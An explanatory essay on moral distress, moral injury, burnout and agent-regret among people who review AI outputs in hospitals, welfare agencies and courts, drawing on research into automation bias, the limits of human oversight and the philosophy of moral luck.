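# Moral distress and burnout among people who review AI decisions, when harm occurs although procedure was followed

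## Who reviews AI decisions, and what are moral distress, moral injury and burnout?

Hospitals, welfare agencies and online platforms use AI systems to produce scores, flags and recommendations about people, and many require staff to look at that output before or after it takes effect. A reviewer is anyone whose job includes approving, correcting or rejecting the output. Human oversight is the wider arrangement, often required by law, under which people monitor an AI system and can intervene. Sometimes a reviewer follows every rule and someone is still harmed. Nurses, psychiatrists and philosophers have coined several terms for what a person may go through afterward. The terms overlap, and most come from medicine or the military and were not developed with software in mind.

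Three invented cases show who the reviewers are. In the first, a radiologist opens a chest scan that a program has already read without marking anything. She reads the scan herself, agrees, and signs a normal report. Eight months later the patient returns with a lung tumour, and a faint shadow is visible on the old scan now that everyone knows where to look.

A nurse works on a ward where software keeps recalculating each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When a score crosses a threshold, she goes through a checklist and calls a doctor. One night a patient's score stays below the threshold until he is already in shock.

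A benefits officer reviews a claim that an AI system has flagged as a probable overpayment. He checks the documents his procedure requires, finds that they support the flag, and approves the suspension of the claimant's benefits. But her employer's wage record was wrong, and she loses her flat before an appeal corrects the error.

The radiologist approves every case and signs each report before it goes out. The benefits officer handles only the exceptions the system sends him, since it pays routine claims by itself. The nurse monitors a running system and steps in when it raises an alert. These jobs differ in what people can later blame themselves for. The radiologist signed the report, while the nurse made no decision about her patient that night and is troubled that an alert never came.

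### Moral distress, narrow and broad

Andrew Jameton, a philosopher who wrote on nursing ethics, introduced the term moral distress in 1984. He used it for nurses who know the right thing to do but face institutional constraints that "make it nearly impossible to pursue the right course of action". *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* divides this into a moral judgement followed by an inability to act on it. Jameton distinguished moral distress from moral uncertainty, where one does not know which values apply, and from moral dilemmas, where clear principles conflict.

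Epstein and Delgado describe a typical case of moral distress in *Understanding and Addressing Moral Distress*. An 82-year-old man with dementia kicks and punches the staff of his nursing home, and three of them have needed emergency treatment. His wife refuses sedation, and the doctors, who see him only briefly, do not grasp how bad the situation is. The nurses are sure what should be done but cannot prescribe it.

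Later writers added internal constraints, such as self-doubt or being trained to follow orders. Constraint of some kind has remained central to the concept. Brown and Solbakk (2026), in *Moral distress*, sorted 58 papers that offered a new or refined understanding of the term. Of these, 25 emphasised institutional constraints, 19 included internal ones, and only 14 went beyond these.

Some reviewers are in exactly the same position as Jameton's nurse. The benefits officer would have been if he had thought the wage record looked odd and wanted to override the flag (depart from the system's recommendation), but his manager forbade overrides without new documents.

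The radiologist does not meet the narrow definition of moral distress. Nobody stopped her from doing anything, and she acted on her own judgement, which was that the scan was normal. She also felt fine at the time. In 1993 Jameton divided moral distress into an initial phase, when the person runs into the obstacle, and a reactive phase, which he defined as what people feel when they do not act on their initial distress. Someone who had no initial distress therefore cannot have the reactive kind. On the narrow definition, a reviewer who followed the procedure in good faith and learned of the harm months later is not morally distressed, even if the harm later distresses her.

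In *A Broader Understanding of Moral Distress* (2018, first published in 2016), Campbell, Ulrich and Grady define moral distress broadly enough to include her. Because "moral distress" is a technical term, ordinary usage cannot settle its scope, so they argue from the term's purpose. They think the condition was worth naming because people who feel morally compromised by their work suffer, and may do the work worse or leave it. Constraint, they argue, is only one cause of that feeling.

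They support this with six cases. In one, which illustrates moral uncertainty, a newly trained surgeon gets a disproportionate share of complicated, poorly insured patients. Several develop complications, and he cannot tell whether to carry on, complain or ask for advice. In another, which illustrates bad moral luck, a psychiatrist persuades a reluctant patient to take a drug for her depression, and two weeks later she kills herself with an overdose of it. He reviews the case and still believes he did what anyone in his position should have done, but he feels terrible. In a third, a doctor spends thirty minutes on an aggressive resuscitation and only begins to wonder whether it was right on the drive home. The other three cases concern mild distress that accumulates, genuine dilemmas, and distress by association with people or organisations that have done something wrong.

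Their definition covers all six: moral distress is any negative emotion or attitude towards oneself that arises from "perceived involvement in a situation that one perceives to be morally undesirable". On this account, a reviewer who is furious with the software vendor but does not feel tainted herself is angry, not morally distressed. Involvement is broad, and the essay expressly includes having oversight of a situation one cannot intervene in, which comes close to describing the nurse and her missing alert.

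Wocial (2016), in *A Misunderstanding of Moral Distress*, objected that the definition is too broad. Campbell and colleagues had expected this objection and answered that researchers can still study one type of moral distress, as those studying constraint have in effect done for decades. Interviews with critical care nurses in *What is ‘moral distress’ in nursing?* also support the broad definition, since the nurses traced their distress to uncertainty and conflict as well as to constraint.

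Brown and Solbakk take a middle position. They define moral distress as the experience of an "I must" conflicting with an "I can't", where the obstacle may simply be that the past cannot be changed. They would call it moral distress when the psychiatrist feels bound to prevent an overdose that has already happened. They would call his lasting sense of responsibility agent-regret, the particular regret a person feels at having been a cause of harm, even without fault. This distinction matters for judging whether the feeling is justified, but the broad definition serves reviewers better for describing who is suffering and why, because it does not require anyone to separate the two feelings first.

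### Moral residue and moral injury

Moral distress often continues after the event that caused it has ended, and this lingering unease is called moral residue. Webster and Baylis described it in 2000 as what people carry with them from times when they seriously compromised themselves or let others compromise them.

Epstein and Hamric, in *Moral Distress, Moral Residue, and the Crescendo Effect*, proposed in 2009 that distress rises steeply within each case and leaves a residue that builds up slowly across cases. In the nursing home example, distress climbs for weeks as nobody acts on the staff's complaints. When the man has a stroke and goes to hospital, distress drops sharply, but not to zero, because the nurses remember that nobody listened. The next such patient reminds them of him, and when that case ends, slightly more residue remains. Epstein and Delgado write that once enough residue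 has built up, staff may go numb to ethical problems, object more forcefully, or burn out.

The crescendo is a preliminary model, and the evidence for it is mixed. If residue accumulates, experienced staff should on average report more distress, which some studies find and others do not. Extending the model to AI review is conjecture, but it is reasonable because repeated similar cases drive the crescendo, and many reviewers see little else.

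Moral injury is the more serious condition, and it has two competing definitions. Jonathan Shay, an American psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans, defined it as a betrayal of what is right, by someone who holds legitimate authority, in a high-stakes situation. Brett Litz and colleagues, psychologists also working on the military, defined it as the lasting harm that can follow from "perpetrating, failing to prevent, or bearing witness to" acts that violate one's deepest moral beliefs. According to *Types of decorations, their social meaning and influence on moral injury*, a soldier with the injury Shay describes blames a trusted superior or the system, while one with the injury Litz describes blames himself, and many soldiers do both at once. *Defining Moral Injury* reports that the field still has no agreed definition.

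The radiologist who keeps thinking that she failed to prevent a death is close to Litz's version of moral injury. If she then discovers that the hospital knew the program missed that kind of tumour and told no one, her experience is close to Shay's version.

Moral injury often occurs with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but the two also differ. *The therapeutic role of self-transcendence in moral injury recovery* explains that PTSD centres on fear after a threat to life, while moral injury centres on guilt, shame and a damaged sense of self. The boundary between moral injury and moral distress is less clear. *Addressing clinician moral distress* (Palmer, Mccullough and colleagues, 2023) treats moral distress as a milder precursor to moral injury that is easier to relieve, but the study was a single survey, so it could not show moral distress turning into moral injury.

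In *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession*, Skeadas, Louie and Roberts (2026) extend the idea of moral injury to content moderators, data labellers and staff who handle abuse on online platforms. This is the nearest application to AI review. They describe people who are praised for doing the job well while believing that the job does harm. The paper is an opinion piece built on an analogy with combat veterans, and they say research is still needed.

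### Burnout and the second victim

Burnout can occur without any moral event. The psychologist Christina Maslach described it as a syndrome of exhaustion, a cynical or detached attitude to the work and the people it serves, and a reduced sense of effectiveness. The World Health Organization adopted much the same description in the eleventh revision of its International Classification of Diseases, and attributes burnout to chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed. It classifies burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition.

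A reviewer could therefore burn out from volume and tedium without ever learning that anyone was harmed, and another could be rested and committed to the job but feel severe guilt over one file. Still, Epstein and Delgado cite a study of nurses that found a correlation between moral distress and aspects of burnout. The correlation doesn't show which comes first, or whether bad staffing produces both.

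In *Medical error*, Wu (2000) used the term second victim for a doctor who makes a harmful error, the first victim being the patient. Wu recalled a fellow trainee who missed signs on a heart tracing that fluid was compressing the patient's heart. Colleagues went over the case repeatedly and pronounced the trainee incompetent.

Wu was writing about mistakes, so his original term leaves out a reviewer who made none, but later definitions include her. According to *Second Victim Phenomenon in an Austrian Hospital*, Susan Scott extended the term in 2009 to professionals traumatised by an unanticipated adverse event, and a 2022 consensus definition covers any health care worker "directly or indirectly involved" who suffers as a result. That definition includes the radiologist and the nurse but not the benefits officer, because he does not work in health care. In *Second victim*, Silva, Mendes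 and colleagues (2026) analysed 41 publications. They would add students and support staff, and they consider the concept still unsettled.

Many people dislike the phrase "second victim". Clarkson, Haskell and colleagues (2019), in *Abandon the term “second victim”*, wrote as relatives of patients who had died after medical failures. They argued that victims bear no responsibility, so the label makes preventable harm look like bad luck and lets institutions avoid accountability. They did not dispute that clinicians need support. Fierce Healthcare's *Why this patient safety advocate argues it's time to stop* quotes a reply by Lawton, who thought the consequences for staff were serious enough to justify "victim" until people agree on a better word. If a reviewer followed every step, bad luck may be a fair description of her part in the harm, but it is a much less fair description of the part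 played by whoever designed the steps, so the families' objection still applies to the designers.

| Term | Cause | When it begins | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral distress, narrow | A constraint on doing what one judges right | During the event | Falls when the situation ends, often leaving residue |
| Moral distress, broad | Feeling implicated in something morally bad, with or without fault | Before, during or after the event | Varies; may be brief and mild |
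| Moral residue | Earlier moral distress | Once the event is over | Long; may grow with repetition |
| Moral injury | Violation of deep moral beliefs, or betrayal by an authority | After a grave event or a series of them | Lasting |
| Burnout | Chronic work stress | Gradually | No fixed course |
| Second victim experience | Involvement in an event that harmed a patient | At the event or on learning of it | Varies; can become chronic without support |

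### How researchers measure these states

The Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals lists 27 troubling situations. Respondents rate how often each one happens and how much it distresses them, both from 0 to 4. Multiplying the two ratings for each situation and adding the products gives a total between 0 and 432. In *Translation and validation of the Japanese version*, Fujii, Katayama and colleagues (2021) tried it on 308 hospital staff, whose mean total was 98. The item with the highest average for both doctors and nurses was giving in to a family's demand for aggressive treatment that the respondent thought wrong. *Prevalence and Risk Factors of Moral Distress Among Surgeons* cautions that no benchmark yet exists for a high or a low score.

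The questionnaire's scoring gives more weight to events that recur. A single devastating event might score 1 for frequency and 4 for distress, which adds 4 points out of a possible 432. The questionnaire also gives respondents the narrow definition of moral distress, as the result of constraints or barriers. A radiologist who is still deeply distressed by one missed tumour could therefore answer every item honestly and get a low score.

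Respondents to the Maslach Burnout Inventory, which Maslach and Susan Jackson published in 1981, rate how often they have certain feelings about work. The version for human services has 22 items and gives separate scores for emotional exhaustion, depersonalisation (treating people as objects) and personal accomplishment. The inventory doesn't cover what caused the feelings, so it can show that a team of reviewers is exhausted but not whether the AI system contributed.

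Burlison and colleagues developed the Second Victim Experience and Support Tool, a questionnaire for second victims. *Translation and psychometric validation of the Finnish version* describes the original as 29 statements that staff rate from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The statements cover psychological and physical distress, confidence in one's own work, support from colleagues, supervisors and the institution, and two outcomes (absence and the wish to leave). A revised version has 35 items and adds resilience.

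None of these three instruments was built for AI review. Adapting the first would be routine. *Moral distress measurement in animal care workers* describes how the instrument's developers revised an older scale by deleting three items and adding eleven, many of them about teams and organisations. An item about approving output without time to check it would be easy to write, but it would still not cover the radiologist's case unless the definition at the top of the questionnaire also changed.

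## How can harm occur when the reviewer did everything the procedure required?

The radiologist, the nurse and the benefits officer all followed their procedures, and someone was harmed each time. Harm despite correct procedure means harm to someone affected by a decision in which the reviewer broke no rule and skipped no required step. It can happen in at least four ways, which differ mainly in who could have prevented it.

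### Four ways it happens

Some errors would survive any check an organisation could realistically run. Even a second reader with an hour to spare might have passed the radiologist's scan as normal. A reader who treated every faint shadow as suspicious would send many healthy people for biopsies, so some tumours will always be missed.

Other misses are predictable because the procedure sets a quota or allows too little time. Suppose a hospital allows ninety seconds per scan and could easily find out that its radiologists catch more in four minutes. In effect, the hospital has chosen to accept a higher rate of misses. Some patients will almost certainly suffer, though nobody knows which ones.

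Sometimes the procedure itself is wrong, or even unlawful. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes how Ofqual, a British exams regulator, used an algorithm in 2020 to adjust students' grades to their schools' past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students suffered disproportionately. An official who checked that the algorithm had run as specified would have found no error. Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare debts was unlawful. The benefits officer's case is another example if his agency's rules let staff suspend payments before anyone asks the claimant about the wage record.

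Finally, a reviewer may see the problem and have to comply anyway. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. The rules allowed advisers to override the category, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser who thought a jobseeker was in the wrong category then had no permitted way to act on it, which is moral distress in Jameton's original sense.

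These causes often occur together, and the Polish advisers were also overworked. It still helps to separate them because they need different remedies. More time per case would reduce hurried misses, but it wouldn't fix an unlawful rule, which a careful reviewer would only apply more reliably. The nurse's case is hard to classify without knowing how her hospital chose the alert threshold. If any lower threshold would have produced more false alarms than the ward could handle, perhaps no feasible check would have helped her patient. If the hospital never tested the threshold, the procedure was at fault.

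*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) sorts failures of human review into five categories: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. A reviewer controls at most part of one category, the human one, because it includes fatigue and overload.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a reviewer signs 22,000 cases a year, or about 100 every working day. One per cent of the cases, 220 a year, contain a serious problem.

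The AI flags 198 of the 220 serious problems (90%) and leaves 22 unflagged. The procedure permits a quick look at each unflagged case. The reviewer catches half of the 22 this way and misses the other 11.

The AI also flags 5% of the 21,780 sound cases, so 1,089 of its 1,287 flags, or about 85%, are false. The reviewer examines every flag, but she gets used to dismissing them and wrongly dismisses 2% of the 198 true ones. That adds about 4 misses.

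The total is about 15 missed problems a year, and for simplicity each one harms somebody. The reviewer has broken no rule, and she has missed a serious problem in only about one case in 1,500. As a formula:

misses = N × p × [(1 − s)(1 − q) + s × d]

N is the number of cases, p the share with a serious problem, s the share of problems the AI flags, q the share of unflagged problems the reviewer catches in the quick look, and d the share of true flags the reviewer wrongly dismisses. Changing one or two of these at a time gives the following totals.

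| Change to the example | Misses a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Half the cases (11,000) | 7 |
| Twice the cases (44,000), same quality of review | 30 |
| Twice the cases, and the more hurried look catches only 30% | 39 |
| AI flags 80% of problems | 26 |
| AI flags 95% | 10 |
| AI flags 99% | 5 |
| AI flags 95%, but the quick look no longer catches anything | 15 |

The last row is the most worrying because the AI overlooks half as many problems as before, but the total missed is the same, since the reviewer no longer finds the ones the AI misses. At 99%, most of the remaining misses are correct flags that the reviewer dismissed, so a better AI also changes which mistakes she makes.

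The example also shows why it can be hard to say what caused a particular harm. If a slower look would catch 80% of the unflagged problems, about 4 of the 11 would still get past her, and the other 7 would be due to the time limit. She may never learn which group a given patient belonged to. The yearly number would also vary around 15, and chance alone would occasionally make it fewer than 10 or more than 20.

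The count leaves out the opposite mistake, upholding a false flag, as the benefits officer did. If the reviewer upheld 1% of the 1,089 false flags, she would wrong about 11 more people a year.

### Automation bias and the limits of attention

The formula treats the reviewer's alertness as fixed, but an AI's output affects how carefully people check. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe the two kinds of error it produces: commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because no alert came. The nurse made an omission error if her patient already looked ill while his score stayed low.

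An error counts as automation bias only if evidence against the machine was available. Jovchevski and colleagues call the bias weak when the person never consults that evidence, and strong when she knows about it and follows the machine anyway. They associate weak bias with negligence and strong bias with misplaced deference. The term excludes errors caused by an unreasonable workload, so a manager who attributes every miss by reviewers on a quota to automation bias may be blaming them for a staffing problem.

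The classic evidence of automation bias comes from a 1992 simulation of an engine fire, in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. The bias has also led to deaths. During the Iraq War in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues, citing a 2004 paper by Cummings, write that the operators followed the automated threat classification even though they had seen that some displays were incorrect. By their definitions, this is strong automation bias.

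Medical experiments find something similar. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%, so expertise protected them only partly. These figures don't predict error rates in a real clinic, because the experimenters made up the suggestions and almost a third of the later ones were wrong.

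A reviewer's attention also fades. In 1948 Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of people watching for brief, infrequent signals. Such studies show that the chance of detecting a target falls the longer a person watches, according to Klein and Feltmate's *The vigilance decrement* (2025). They describe two explanations. Watchers may become worse at telling targets from non-targets, or they may start to require more evidence before reporting a target. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, links this decline to missed threats at security checkpoints and to medical errors.

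In the worked example, about one in 940 unflagged cases contains a problem, so the reviewer meets one only roughly once a fortnight. The laboratory findings may not fully apply to her work, because a scan stays on the screen for as long as the reviewer is allowed to look at it, while Mackworth's signals vanished. The findings fit the nurse's job better, since she has to notice a change when it happens.

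Good AI may make the problem worse. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The last row of the table shows an extreme version of this. Putting in less effort when the system seems confident is sensible in most cases, but it leaves reviewers least prepared when the system is confident and wrong.

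### Accepting too much and overriding too much

People do not defer to AI in every case. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. The work deserved an 8 for some teachers and a 2 for others, so the mark was always three points too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so anyone could work out the fair mark.

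Teachers corrected an unfairly harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it. Those who thought a colleague had given it ended up on average 1.4 points away from the fair mark, and under the AI label the gap was 22% larger, by the study's adjusted estimate. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The effect of the label on harsh marks appeared mainly among younger, more highly educated and more technically confident teachers. Perceived competence may explain it, since teachers who rated the grader as more competent corrected the harsh mark less. However, the error was unusually easy to find, and teachers might defer more or less in real marking.

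Telling reviewers to override the AI more often can also lead to harm, because overrides can be harmful too. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person's own judgement, people took its advice only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

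People correctly disagreed with the AI in 21% of all cases and incorrectly in 13%. Per 1,000 cases, they made roughly 140 errors by rejecting good advice and 26 by accepting bad advice. The AI in these datasets was right 77% of the time. With a more accurate system, a larger share of disagreements would be the person's mistake, so a fixed habit of overriding the AI would do more damage.

Radiologists can also give AI too little weight. In an earlier experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, access to AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, partly because they underweighted the predictions. This seems to contradict the mammogram study, where readers followed bad suggestions in large numbers. One possible explanation is that those readers had come to trust the AI after ten correct suggestions in a row, whereas people who have already reached their own view tend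 to stick to it. No experiment discussed here tests this explanation directly.

Judges can cause harm when they override an algorithm's recommendation. Courts in several parts of the United States give judges a computed risk score when they decide whether to hold a defendant before trial. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites evidence that judges frequently override recommendations to release, which raises detention rates, and that they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. However, *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, reports a study in which a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm. An agency that permits overrides gets both judges who improve on the algorithm and judges who do harm, and it may not be able to tell them apart until it has tracked their decisions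 for years.

### What oversight policies take for granted

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them rely on people being able to oversee algorithms, but most research suggests that people can't do this reliably.

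According to this argument, an agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Giving reviewers discretion helps only if they know when to use it, and people are bad at judging which outputs are wrong. "Meaningful" oversight usually means that the reviewer may override the system, understands it, and weighs all the relevant information. But people override badly, explanations can increase their trust in wrong recommendations, and automation bias persists even after training and instructions to check the system's output.

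The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983. An organisation usually automates a task because the machine does it better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to check the machine. Green adds that checking a prediction can be harder than making one. He therefore thinks the policies also do harm by making a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt.

The EDPS reached similar conclusions in a list of twelve mistaken assumptions. The first two in the table are about the technology, the next seven are about how people and machines interact, and the last three are about the people.

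| Mistaken assumption | An example of its failure |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in expected conditions | A Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky in 2016 |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions, including heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists became less accurate when AI suggestions were wrong |
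| No decision is automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a reoffending score that was officially only advice |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | Ofqual's external advisory group could not alter the grading algorithm |
| People and machines do better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic control before two fatal crashes |
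| Reviewers have workable ways to override | Polish job advisers lacked time, training and clear guidelines |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose treatments less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
| Oversight makes up for a weak system | IBM's Watson for Oncology gave unsafe advice that many doctors could not confidently challenge |
| Reviewers know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret a partner-violence score |
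| Reviewers are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a show when it killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| Reviewers have fitting intentions | Robodebt staff worked to targets that rewarded volume |

The examples were all selected from failures, so they show that each assumption can be false but not how often it is. In some of them, the reviewer also didn't follow procedure. The Uber driver, for instance, was plainly not doing her job. But Chiodo and colleagues point out that the car first warned of the collision 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about human reaction time. Even a driver who had waited attentively for that alert could not have prevented the death.

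### What imperfect review can still prevent

Reviewers can still prevent harm. In the worked example, the AI alone would miss 22 serious problems a year. The reviewer finds 11 of those but wrongly dismisses 4 that the AI had flagged, so the number missed falls to 15 and seven fewer people are harmed each year. She also clears nearly all of the 1,089 false flags. In a benefits office, each flag she clears might mean a family keeps its income.

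In the experiments, too, reviewers corrected some errors. The Greek teachers started from a mark that was three points wrong and on average removed between a third and a half of the error, even when the mark was labelled as coming from an AI. Green concedes that call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. People with AI advice did better than the AI alone in some of the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, but worse in others.

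Neither critic wants to abolish review. Green wants agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and the EDPS treats review as one of several complementary safeguards.

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare review with. The hypothetical reviewer prevents harm compared with the AI running alone. But if a slower service with no AI would catch 95% of the 220 problems, it would miss 11, four fewer than the AI and the reviewer together. If the agency would never have bought the AI without a reviewer to sign for it, her presence made the worse arrangement possible, even though she improves its outcomes every day. The comparison hardly matters when the rule itself is unlawful, because her accuracy only ensures that the rule is applied to everyone it covers.

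## Is a reviewer who followed the procedure right to feel bad?

Most people think nobody deserves blame for what they could not help. Philosophers usually split this idea into two conditions, which Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, trace to Aristotle. Under the control condition, a person is morally responsible for an action only if she had control over it or lost control through recklessness. Under the knowledge condition, she must also have understood well enough what she was doing and what would probably follow, unless her ignorance was negligent.

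Suppose no reasonable reader would have seen the faint shadow on the scan the radiologist reviewed. Then she does not meet the knowledge condition for blame, and blaming her would be inappropriate. Yet she feels implicated in the patient's illness in a way that a colleague who only hears about the case does not. Either her feeling is mistaken, or something other than blame can connect a person to a harm.

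A reviewer can also follow the procedure and still be at fault. She can complete every step while barely paying attention, or keep quiet for years about a rule she knows is bad. It is hardest to say whether a reviewer is right to feel bad when she took reasonable care and had no reason to object, so it helps to start with that case.

### The lorry driver

The philosopher Bernard Williams, who coined the phrase "moral luck" in 1976, gave the example of a blameless lorry driver whose vehicle hits and kills a child. In Sussman's (2014) *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, the driver is sober, attentive and driving a well-kept vehicle at a safe speed when the child darts out. Everyone who hears of the accident is sorry, but Williams thought the driver would feel something more, which he called agent-regret, and would be right to feel it. He wrote that never having such feelings would be "a kind of insanity".

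Sussman distinguishes agent-regret from two more familiar feelings.

| Feeling | Who can sensibly feel it | Does it imply fault? | What it moves the person to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | Anyone, including a stranger who reads the news | No | Wish that things had gone otherwise |
| Agent-regret | The person whose action did the harm | No | Make amends in person |
| Remorse | The person who did wrong | Yes | Apologise, make amends and accept blame |

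It matters that the driver makes amends himself. Williams thought an insurance payment to the parents would not satisfy him, as it would if he merely thought it unfair for them to bear the whole loss. Similarly, the benefits officer might still want to write to the claimant himself even if his agency repaid her in full. Williams did not expect the feeling to last for ever, but saw it as something the driver has to start from and work through.

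### Luck in how things turn out

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel took up the problem in an essay also called "Moral Luck", which McCracken and Stanley reprint in *Responsibility and Moral Luck*. Nagel wrote that moral luck occurs when part of what someone does depends on factors beyond his control and we judge him for that part anyway. He discussed luck in outcomes, in temperament, in the situations a person meets, and in the earlier causes that shape his choices.

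Nagel did not count the faultless driver as a case of moral bad luck, because the driver will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for. If the driver had put off having his brakes checked, and this contributed to the death, he would blame himself for killing a child. An equally negligent driver on an empty road would blame himself only slightly. Nagel observed that in such cases our judgements seem to follow the product of the fault and the seriousness of the outcome. He found this pattern hard to defend but also hard to give up, and he offered no solution.

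If blame is fault multiplied by harm, the careful radiologist deserves none, however terrible the outcome, because her fault is zero. But if a reviewer's fault is small, the outcome makes an enormous difference to how much blame she deserves. A reviewer who signs 100 cases a day will be tired or distracted during some of them, and nearly all of those poor reviews do no harm because nearly all the cases are sound. When one coincides with a serious problem, a lapse that all her colleagues commit every week leads to a missed diagnosis.

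### The case that the feeling is a mistake

One view is that the reviewer's bad feeling is natural but she should try to get over it, because she has done nothing she needs to answer for. This view is part of what Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, calls the rationalist position, which holds that equal fault deserves equal blame, whatever happens next. Rationalists can explain why people feel otherwise. We mostly hear about carelessness when it has caused harm, we suspect carelessness when harm occurs, and shock and grief make people want someone to blame.

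Sussman eventually defends agent-regret, but first he makes a strong case for explaining it away. The driver cannot be certain that he was blameless, and most people are biased in their own favour. Withholding an apology one owes is also worse than offering one that nobody needed. He therefore has reason to act as if he were at fault until someone less biased clears him. The parents will probably blame him too, and arguing with them would be cruel. These are good reasons for a blameless person to behave contritely, but they do not show that contrition is strictly correct. On this view, a driver who felt nothing would worry us because he was probably complacent or shallow.

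Much of this fits the radiologist. She cannot remember how carefully she looked at one scan eight months ago, and now that she knows where the shadow is, she cannot see the scan as she did then, so some self-suspicion is reasonable.

But the feeling can continue after the suspicion ends. Suppose five colleagues read the old scan, mixed in with other scans and without knowing the outcome, and all five pass it as normal. She then has good evidence that she was not careless. If the feeling were only a reasonable doubt about her own conduct, she should now feel about the patient roughly as those five colleagues do, but most people would find it strange if she did.

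A rationalist can reply that this sense of strangeness is itself a habit, formed by the many cases in which nobody settles the doubt. The reply is fair, and intuition alone does not refute it. Anyone who thinks the feeling is fitting needs to explain what is right about it.

### The case that the feeling fits without fault

Wolf agrees with the rationalists about blame but thinks they leave something out. She imagines the driver with the bad brakes reasoning that thousands of people are just as negligent, so he is no more a murderer than they are. He may be right, and he may blame himself for the brakes exactly as much as he should. But his detachment disturbs Wolf, because he treats only what he willed as part of himself and regards the child's death as having little to do with him.

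Wolf thinks there is a virtue, which has no name, of being ready to take responsibility for what one does and for its effects, understood broadly. Someone with this virtue who breaks a vase offers to pay for it even if it is unclear whether he was at fault. A bystander who made the same offer would be generous but a little puzzling. The virtue is partly generosity and partly an acceptance that we affect other people by accident as well as on purpose. Wolf adds that a person can also take on too much responsibility.

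Wolf's view explains why we can reasonably want the driver to feel bad and also want his friends to tell him how little of it was his fault. Other people should judge him by his fault alone, but he has a connection to the death that they lack. Similarly, a manager can be right to tell the radiologist that she did nothing wrong, and the radiologist can still reasonably feel bad. Wolf's main examples involve some negligence, but she extends the point to people who were not at fault. She thinks agent-regret may be appropriate for them, but guilt is not.

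Margaret Urban Walker, in another essay that McCracken and Stanley reprint, gives other people a reason to value this virtue. She imagines a wrongdoer who admits his negligence but says it would be unfair to judge him for the unlucky result. She argues that we would lose trust in him, and that we cannot easily do without that trust because we depend so much on one another. A patient has a similar interest in a doctor who would not shrug off a missed tumour, whoever was to blame.

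Sussman has two main objections to Wolf. First, if accepting the effects of one's actions is a virtue, it is unclear why it should concern mainly harmful effects. A cyclist who accidentally knocks a child out of a lorry's path may be glad, but the parents do not owe him the gratitude they would owe a rescuer. Wolf explicitly left this question about good effects open. Second, if agent-regret contains no self-reproach, it may amount to a wish that one had not been the person involved, and the driver's wife could equally wish that he had not been.

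Sussman's own account starts just before the accident, when the driver is an innocent threat. He has done nothing wrong, but a bystander would be entitled to ram his lorry to save the child. Bad luck has briefly made him and the family enemies. Afterwards they need a way to acknowledge together that this is over, and because no ritual exists for this, people borrow the ritual of apology. The driver asks for forgiveness and can expect to hear that there is nothing to forgive. The lucky cyclist needs no such ritual because he was never a threat to the family. If the parents never absolve the driver, Sussman thinks he may eventually absolve himself.

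The benefits officer's case fits this account well. He acted reasonably, but he cut off money that the claimant was entitled to, and she was justified in fighting him with every appeal available. An apology would acknowledge that. The nurse's case fits less well. Sussman thinks a blameless failure to act creates this kind of conflict only if someone else would have been entitled to force the person to act. That might be true if the patient's wife begged the nurse to call a doctor and the nurse reasonably trusted the low score. But if nobody noticed anything wrong, the nurse has only a personal regret that the harm happened on her shift.

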